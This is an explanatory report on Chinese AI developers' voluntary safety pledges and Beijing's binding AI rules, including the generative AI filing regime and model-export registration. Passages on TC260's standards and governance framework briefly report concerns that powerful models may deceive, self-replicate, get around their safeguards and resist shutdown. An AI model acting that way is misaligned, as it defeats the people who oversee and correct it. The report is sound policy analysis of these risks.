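# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and Beijing's position on binding rules

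## The companies, the state bodies and the kinds of rule at issue

Since May 2024, Chinese AI developers have published a series of promises about the safety of their models. Some signed a declaration abroad, and seventeen signed one in China. In December 2026 DeepSeek, the developer best known outside China, set out conditions that its strongest models must meet before anyone may download them. No court enforces these promises. Over the same period, the Chinese government wrote rules that regulators do enforce. They cover what AI services may show the public, the labelling of AI-made content and, most recently, which models may leave the country. The government has been far less willing to let outsiders inspect Chinese developers.

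The promises mostly concern frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers can distribute these models in two ways. With hosted access, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), and its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, stay on the developer's servers. With open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer can filter or withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights it has published.

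### The developers

Four of the eight main developers are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Baidu, large internet companies that pay for their models with revenue from advertising, games, online retail and cloud computing. The other four are younger firms that depend on income from their models, and their accounts show that they began earning it only recently.

Zhipu, a Beijing company that now trades as Z.ai, had revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026. According to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), 86.5 percent of that came from its open platform and API, which replaced on-premises installations as its main source of income. MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of 116.6 million US dollars for the same period, with 63.4 percent from its platform and enterprise services and the rest from consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo. Both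 companies trade in Hong Kong and lose money. *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*, a Reuters report in The Standard, attributes the growth to demand for cheap models built on open releases, so a company can give away model weights and still sell access to the models.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, sells chatbot subscriptions and enterprise access, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It is still private, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reported plans to list in the first quarter of 2027.

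DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose co-founder Liang Wenfeng paid for it from the fund and long turned outside investors away. He began accepting outside money in 2026 to pay for computing capacity, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes, except for China's state-backed AI investment fund, which bought in directly and kept its voting rights. A later round included the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, among other investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. Liang still held 67.4 percent afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek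 founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), so the state fund cannot outvote him, though it may have influence without votes.

| Developer (main models) | Owner or listing | Main income | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private; founder holds about two-thirds | API fees; earlier, hedge-fund money | Yes; conditions for the strongest models since December 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Online retail, cloud | Yes, for much of the Qwen family |
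| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Listed in Hong Kong | Games, advertising, payments | Some models |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Private | Advertising and sales on Douyin and TikTok | A few models; Doubao itself is hosted |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong | Search advertising, cloud | Some models since 2025 |
| Zhipu / Z.ai (GLM) | Listed in Hong Kong | Platform and API | Yes |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Private; listing planned for 2027 | Subscriptions, enterprise access | Yes |
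| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | Platform and API, consumer apps | Yes |

The eight companies' interests overlap. Tencent has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot while building its own models, and Alibaba owns part of Moonshot and competes with it. The companies also differ in how much they disclose, since the listed ones must publish accounts while DeepSeek has no routine duty to publish anything.

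### The state bodies

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both promotes and regulates the AI industry. In August 2025 it led a draft measure on ethics review of AI work, which is covered in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), writes policy studies and tests models on a platform called Fangsheng. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings companies and universities together and issued the seventeen-company pledge of December 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, suggests that companies have a commercial motive for taking part in CAICT's tests, because a good score helps sell their products.

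The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and decides which generative AI services may open to the public. The Commerce Ministry controls technology exports, and in October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases and overseas licences under its procedures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, steers industrial policy and in July 2026 called for faster work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The Foreign Ministry represents China on AI abroad. In September 2024 its minister, Wang Yi, presented a plan at the United Nations to help other countries build AI capacity.

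The pledges thus come from the industry ministry's side of the government. The Cyberspace Administration holds the power to block a service, and the Commerce Ministry holds the power to block an export. A promise made through AIIA binds neither of them, and a foreign negotiator can infer little from it about what the Foreign Ministry would sign.

### Four kinds of obligation

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if broken. Examples include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Zhipu signed in Seoul in May 2024, the AIIA commitments and DeepSeek's own release policy. A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation and perhaps some customers, but it can also rewrite the pledge.

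A binding domestic rule has the force of law or of a mandatory standard, and a company that breaks it faces a penalty or the refusal of a licence. China has written many such rules, each for a particular use of AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces them from rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, through rules on synthetic media in January 2023, to rules on services that imitate human companions in 2026. A duty to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. China still has no general AI law. Mint sees China's reliance on the state as a fundamental difference from the United States, since many Chinese safeguards do not depend on voluntary commitments by companies.

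A foreign law can apply to a Chinese company without Beijing's agreement. The European Union's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries systemic risk, and the provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Releasing a model with open weights reduces some of the paperwork the Act requires, but not for models in this class. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This oversight is fully external, because neither the company nor the Chinese state controls the examiner, but a developer can largely escape it by leaving the EU market.

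An international agreement with inspections requires the consent of the state being inspected. The standard example is the inspection system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); no comparable body exists for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If the figures do not add up, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. China has no such general duty because it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, but since 1989 it has offered the agency a list of civilian facilities from which inspectors may choose.

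A government can want strict rules at home and still refuse inspectors from abroad. The United States did both with dangerous pathogens. In July 2001 it rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have sent international teams to laboratories and factories, arguing that the visits would put national security and trade secrets at risk. Less than a year later it passed a law requiring laboratories that held listed pathogens to register with the federal government, with prison terms for those who did not. Strict Chinese regulation of AI is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that Beijing would accept foreign inspection of Chinese AI.

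### The filing regime for generative AI

The filing regime is the first domestic rule a company faces when it offers a public chatbot. It rests on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 with the consent of six other bodies, including the industry ministry and the planning commission. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An earlier, stricter draft, to which companies had objected, lacked this exemption.

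Within that scope, a provider must undergo a security assessment and file if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These terms come from earlier internet rules and cover most public chatbots. According to Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provider applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the application to the national regulator, which publishes a number for each approved service. An app that only calls a filed model through an API needs just a lighter registration with the local office. *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, adds that a firm must normally file in its own right if it puts an unfiled open-weight model on its servers and offers it to the public. Heavy retraining of a filed model can also require the firm to file, though no published rule sets the threshold.

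The procedure known as "filing" works much like a licence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing consultancy that draws on a Chinese compliance firm and other analysts, reports that regulators get access to the model before launch and that both the provincial and the national office must approve it. The test follows a technical document that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in February 2024. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions drawn from a second bank, which it ought to decline, and no more than 5 percent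 of those from a third, which it ought to answer. The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by training its model to refuse questions about politics.

The register has grown quickly, from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The latest count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered applications. These are not counts of models or of companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. A single phone can have several filing numbers. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) lists three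 on the Chinese versions of recent iPhones, one for Apple's own service, which Apple filed in July 2026, and two for Alibaba models.

Regulators pursue providers that skip the procedure. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration opened a campaign against abuses in AI applications, with failure to file or register among its first targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Mondaq's lawyers, who do not say how many of these were filing cases. China's rules also apply to foreign providers that serve its public. If their services break the rules, Article 20 lets the regulator call for "technical measures", as Zhang (2023) explained in *China*, for the US Law Library of Congress. In practice, this means blocking them.

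None of this tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, run a serious cyberattack or escape human control. One reason is that the duty to file applies to services that can sway opinion or mobilise people, and the regulator that receives the applications has a background in online content. The tests also rely on a question bank, which shows only whether a model gives forbidden answers. A test for catastrophic risk has to measure what the model can do, for instance by giving it tools and a network to attack, or by checking whether it helps a novice through the hard steps of a laboratory protocol.

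TC260's technical document mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication, according to Concordia AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the first draft of the national standard meant to succeed that document left these risks out. The committee covered them instead in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the framework's third version, of September 2026, warns that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being switched off.

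The Measures also do not cover models that are not offered to the public in China. A developer can train a frontier model and use it internally without filing. It can also publish the weights on a foreign platform, which carries no duty under the Measures unless someone then offers the model to the public in China. Until the Commerce Ministry turned to model exports in October 2026, the releases that most worried foreign governments were therefore largely outside the regime that Chinese developers knew best.

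## May 2024 to February 2025: Zhipu and two other Chinese firms sign the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. MiniMax and 01.AI, a smaller Chinese developer, joined in February 2025. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would recognise and handle severe risks. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published one, but most of the other commitments are hard for them to verify.

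### What the signatories promised

The text, reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments, and the first four form a sequence. A signatory first assesses the risks of a frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. The company then sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable unless safeguards reduced them. It explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. Next it describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or protection of unreleased weights against theft.

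Under the fourth commitment, a company whose model reaches a threshold may keep developing or releasing it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company sets its own thresholds, but it must be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that signed in Seoul, later set several. One is the point at which a model could enable a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

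Under the other four commitments, signatories must keep improving their methods, give named people the responsibility and resources to apply them, and tell outsiders what they are doing. They agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Each company is to publish the framework, information on how it carries the framework out, and its reasons for any later change of approach. It may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Zhipu's is Beijing. Signatories should also consider test results from independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies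 their governments deem appropriate". Zhipu's signature therefore gave no foreign government a right to test or inspect its models.

Two features of the Seoul commitments matter particularly for Chinese developers. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it had no frontier model to assess. They also contain much about protecting unreleased weights but nothing specific about weights that a company publishes on purpose. Read strictly, the fourth commitment is harder on open-weight developers, who would have to show before release that the model stays below the threshold without relying on filters or account bans.

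### Why Zhipu was the only Chinese company in Seoul

The organisers approached some other Chinese companies about signing before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Singer, a fellow there, adds that their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He does not name the companies or report their answers.

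Singer suggests that red lines might have been unwelcome because the Chinese government wanted to show that it was encouraging AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years. Firm limits on development could have looked like overregulation. He offers this as a reason why the AIIA commitments of December 2024 put less weight on thresholds than the Seoul text. It may also explain why companies stayed away in May, though that is an inference. On the second day of the summit, 27 states and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. China was not among them, according to the law firm Freshfields, so a Chinese company that signed the corporate text was promising something its government had not endorsed.

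Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, commented briefly in the UK government's announcement of the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would transform many aspects of life and that developers had a responsibility to make it safe. He called for "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". He did not mention thresholds or the framework, and he gave no reason for signing.

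Zhipu's motives therefore have to be inferred from its circumstances. It ranked third among suppliers of language models to Chinese businesses, according to Singer, and business customers may care more about a supplier's safety record than users of a free chatbot do. Its best-known backers were Chinese, among them Alibaba companies, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi, but it was also raising money abroad. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round that became public at the end of May 2024, so Zhipu was probably negotiating with the fund when it signed the commitments. Signing required little of Zhipu at the time, and a place beside Google and OpenAI on a list announced by two governments could have helped it with both customers and investors.

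Chinese researchers also supported the commitments, though no other Chinese firm had yet joined Zhipu in signing them. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute there, welcomed the commitments in the same British announcement. So did Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, and Zeng Yi, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI. Zeng wanted companies to make their thresholds compatible with one another. None of the three spoke for a developer, but their support suggests that Zhipu risked little embarrassment at home.

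### The American listing and two late signatories

In mid-January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The department alleged that Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu rejected the allegation, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an American non-profit's twice-yearly grading of AI developers, notes that it still denies military ties. The listing chiefly threatened Zhipu's access to American technology, including advanced chips, because the department refuses licences for such companies by default.

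The decision came eight months after Zhipu had signed in Seoul and less than four weeks before its framework was due. Washington had never offered signatories an exemption from export controls, and the allegation concerned military research, which the Seoul text does not cover. Even so, the listing probably weakened one reason to cooperate, the hope that a safety pledge would earn Zhipu better treatment from the US government.

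Zhipu still had other reasons to make safety commitments, since the Entity List does not stop customers or investors outside the United States from dealing with it. The company continued to answer foreign questions about safety, completing the Future of Life Institute's surveys in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to the second survey. It is doubtful that investors reward this openness. After Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) attributed international interest in Chinese developers to open-source releases, performance and low cost. It did not list safety, though a promotional article is weak evidence of what investors want.

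Other Chinese companies still signed after the listing. MLex (2025) reported that on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added MiniMax, 01.AI and two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, to the signatories. Alibaba and Tencent had backed both MiniMax and Zhipu. 01.AI specialised in open models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had been an executive at Google and Microsoft. MiniMax may have had a commercial motive, since it already offered consumer apps abroad and a pledge recognised by a foreign government might reassure users and regulators there.

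Singer had hoped that the Paris summit would bring many more Chinese signatures, and with them Chinese frameworks to compare with the Western ones. The largest Chinese developers did not sign. The Future of Life Institute still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories in 2026.

### Who published a safety framework

Many companies missed the deadline or met only part of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), an American group that tracks companies' promises, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully met the pledge, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, shows only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia, though both companies published frameworks later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories, none of them Chinese, had a framework.

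| Status in December 2025, according to METR | Chinese signatories | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | None | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | None | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute |

The two companies in the middle row published something narrower than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

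Zhipu has given conflicting accounts of whether it has published a safety framework. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) index survey, it said that its framework was published and being implemented. METR listed no such document five months later, and in the 2026 survey Zhipu chose the answer that it had published no official framework "yet". The second answer is more credible, because it agrees with METR's list and reflects badly on Zhipu. The first may have been a mistake, or it may have referred to a document that METR would not count. The institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, also records no published framework for Zhipu. The latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which both were still among the companies without a framework.

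The surveys give some idea of why Zhipu published no framework. In both years the company said that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI under control. It declined to publish the plan, saying in 2025 that its models had not reached AGI and in 2026 that the field was developing quickly and much remained uncertain. Neither reason would excuse the missing framework. The signatories knew in Seoul that the science was unsettled, so they allowed themselves to change their approach later as long as they explained the change in public. Zhipu's lag behind the best American models is not much of a defence either, since Naver and G42 were not leading the field and both published frameworks.

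Zhipu may tell its own government more than it tells the public. In the 2025 survey, it reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI both said they had no such written requirement. Zhipu's policy would fit the Seoul provision that lets companies share sensitive details with their home governments. But outsiders can't check it, and because the limit is secret, the public doesn't know what would trigger a report.

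The three Chinese companies did worse as a group than the other seventeen, twelve of which published frameworks. The Entity listing cannot be the general explanation, since MiniMax and 01.AI were not on the list when they signed. Nationality may not fully explain the difference either. The three Chinese signatories, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, all release model weights, and they make up five of the six companies with no framework. A developer that releases its weights may find it awkward to promise safeguards that others can remove. Meta, however, published a framework while it was releasing its Llama models openly, and under that framework it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. The companies without frameworks also tend to be small next to Google or Microsoft, and six cases are too few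 to separate the effect of size from that of release policy.

Western companies have also come under legal pressure. California requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to a million dollars per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Signatories of the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, must give the EU's AI Office a framework. That includes Mistral, which had not published one as of mid-2026. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have taken no public position on the code, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also links the fuller frameworks that five American developers published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Western companies have therefore taken some of their steps since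 Seoul to comply with the law or prepare for it. These steps do not prove that they take voluntary promises more seriously than Chinese companies do.

At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

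Publishing a framework is also a fairly easy requirement to meet. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" where a company would have to decide whether to stop, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

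The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. Critics could document these changes by comparing successive versions of the companies' published frameworks. Zhipu's limits are internal, so it could loosen them without anyone outside the company knowing, except perhaps its regulator.

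## The seventeen-company pledge of December 2024 and the pledges that followed it

On 24 December 2024, seven months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, seventeen companies endorsed AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They included most of China's leading AI developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which had not signed in Seoul. The AIIA commitments are more detailed than the Seoul ones on data and computer security, but they set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

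### The six commitments

The alliance published the pledge in Chinese and English, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) reprints the English version. In the first commitment, each company promises to name a leader responsible for safety and security, set up specialised teams, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. Each company also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but the text defines neither phrase.

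The second commitment requires experts to red-team a model (attack it to find out how it can be made to misbehave) before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. The list doesn't include weapons or cyberattacks, so the commitment applies more clearly to a model that recommends the wrong drug dose than to one that helps someone grow a pathogen.

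The third and fourth commitments deal with conventional security. Companies promise to look for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious examples in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, control access to it, and stop models from revealing trade secrets or users' private information. Other promises are to monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems, hire or train people to try to break in, and plan how to respond to incidents. Server security would also help protect unreleased model weights from theft, although the text does not mention weights.

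The fifth commitment is to disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it should be used and what its limits and risks are. A company may do this in the model's documentation or service agreement. The sixth is to study risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Nothing else in the pledge concerns loss of control.

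The pledge's line on open source is short, but the Seoul text has no equivalent. Singer points out that the line covers the part of the market where Chinese models compete best abroad. It is hard to say what measures would be appropriate. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, concedes that simple back-end protections are difficult to apply to open models. A developer would have to act before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing a copy with the safeguards removed, or keeping the weights to itself. The pledge requires none of these, and a company could argue that a licence forbidding misuse was enough.

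### The signatories

Many of the seventeen are not frontier developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI build large general-purpose models, and so does ByteDance, which signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek also train their own. SenseTime and Megvii became known for face recognition, and Fourth Paradigm sells AI systems to businesses. The other four are Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba; 360, a security software firm; China Mobile; and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. DeepSeek appears on the English list as DeepQuest, a translation of its registered name.

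Moonshot was the only one of the eight main developers that did not sign, even though its backers Alibaba and Tencent both did. It had not signed the Seoul commitments either. The phone maker Xiaomi and the model developer StepFun are also missing from the December pledge. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo later signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists calling for red lines, so the company's absence may not reflect its leaders' views. AIIA described the seventeen as the first companies to sign, so those missing from the list did not necessarily refuse.

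Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None was a leading frontier developer. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

### Comparison with Seoul

All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments also signed the AIIA commitments, so both sets apply to them. Only the AIIA commitments apply to the other signatories, including DeepSeek.

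| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models generally, with extra testing for large ones | Frontier models only |
| Responsibility | A named leader and specialised teams | Named people with authority and resources |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Published thresholds for severe risk, with reasons |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
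| If safeguards fail | No promise to halt | No development or release if risk would exceed the threshold |
| Security | Training data, user data, software and hardware | Safeguards that keep risk below the threshold, including protection of unreleased weights |
| Open-source release | "Appropriate safety measures" | Nothing specific |
| Public information | Safety measures; each model's abilities, limits and risks | The safety framework, how the company applies it and why it changes |
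| Outside testing | None specified | Companies consider results from independent evaluators and governments |
| Deadline | None in the text | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The baselines in the first commitment are the closest the AIIA text comes to thresholds. In computer security, a baseline is usually the minimum protection every system must have, whereas a Seoul threshold is an upper limit on danger. The Chinese wording, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally means safety risk baselines "that fit actual needs", which leaves each company to decide what it needs.

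CAICT's 2026 report gives some idea of how the institute interprets these limits. It cites Alibaba as an example of a company with clear red lines, whose compliance requirements cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. The report also recommends that companies decide how much frontier risk they will accept, but it illustrates this with an American company's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

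The missing promise to halt matters most when a developer finds a serious danger it cannot fix. Suppose testing shows that its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer had signed in Seoul, it would have promised not to release the model. Under the AIIA text, it could publish the weights with a warning in the documentation and argue that it had followed its own risk procedures. Others might object that a warning was not an "appropriate" measure, but they would have no agreed standard to cite. The two texts differ less in practice, because none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul is known to have published thresholds.

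In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), Alex Colville questions whether the signatories mean the same thing by "safety" as Western developers do. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and Chinese regulators also use it for political security. Ten of the seventeen companies contributed to generative AI standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville concludes that the pledge probably reflects the same priorities. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and described the government's support for minority cultures, while Alibaba's suggested some.

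The overlap in names is weak evidence for his reading. Companies have a commercial interest in helping to draft standards they will have to meet, whatever they think of those standards, and the pledge does not mention political content. His doubt about red-teaming is more persuasive. The pledge does not specify which dangers testers should look for, so a company could count the bank of questions it already uses to get a chatbot approved as red-teaming. CAICT's safety benchmark, which it runs through AIIA, originally covered content red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision added frontier risks.

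### Why there are no thresholds

Some later events fit Singer's suggestion that Beijing did not want to look restrictive. In March 2025, the standing committee of China's legislature promised only further research on AI legislation. CAICT's 2026 report describes a worldwide shift in attention from broad risks to those that hold back industrial use, and puts more emphasis on realizing AI's economic value.

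But Beijing was willing to restrict AI in other ways. Regulators already had to approve public chatbots before launch, and in July 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes. A threshold that a company set for itself would have been a mild restriction by comparison.

State-linked institutions were also willing to discuss thresholds. In February 2025, leading universities, laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. That July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical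 weapons, self-replication and other dangers. CAICT had referred the signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's threshold-based frameworks and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk.

Singer may therefore be right that officials did not want to tell companies when to stop, but a general aversion to red lines cannot be the whole explanation. Thresholds appeared in a research laboratory's framework and in a document meant for foreign counterparts, but not in the text that companies were expected to carry out. A simpler possible explanation is the mix of signatories. A phone carrier or a face-recognition company has little use for a threshold on biological weapons, and an alliance that wanted many signatures had reason to choose terms that all its members could accept. The frontier developers also had a commercial reason to prefer a pledge with no promise to halt. No direct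 evidence shows which reason mattered most to the drafters.

### The ministry's role and the precedent of 2019

The pledge is presented as industry self-regulation, but CAICT says it drafted the text and released it through AIIA. Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. A company that ignored the pledge would be disregarding something the ministry had encouraged, but the text contains no penalties or complaints procedure. It relies on "the oversight of all stakeholders" without specifying how they would exercise it.

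CAICT can still apply pressure. It asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which would set requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control, covering much the same subjects as the first commitment. In December 2024 the ministry set up an AI standards committee with a group on safety and governance, and the committee later planned to finish a series of standards within two to three years. Industry standards are voluntary in China, but customers can write them into contracts and regulators can refer to them in rules, so parts of the pledge could become binding without a new AI law.

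An earlier AIIA pledge is the main precedent for a promise becoming law. On 31 May 2019, the alliance released a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline and invited comments until 30 June, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains the full text, which has eighteen articles. Signatories would keep AI systems under human control, make the systems' decisions explainable, protect privacy, test algorithms for discrimination and accept "society's supervision". Singer writes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials also made recommendations in 2019 and 2020, which formed the basis of China's March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its January 2023 rules on deepfakes.

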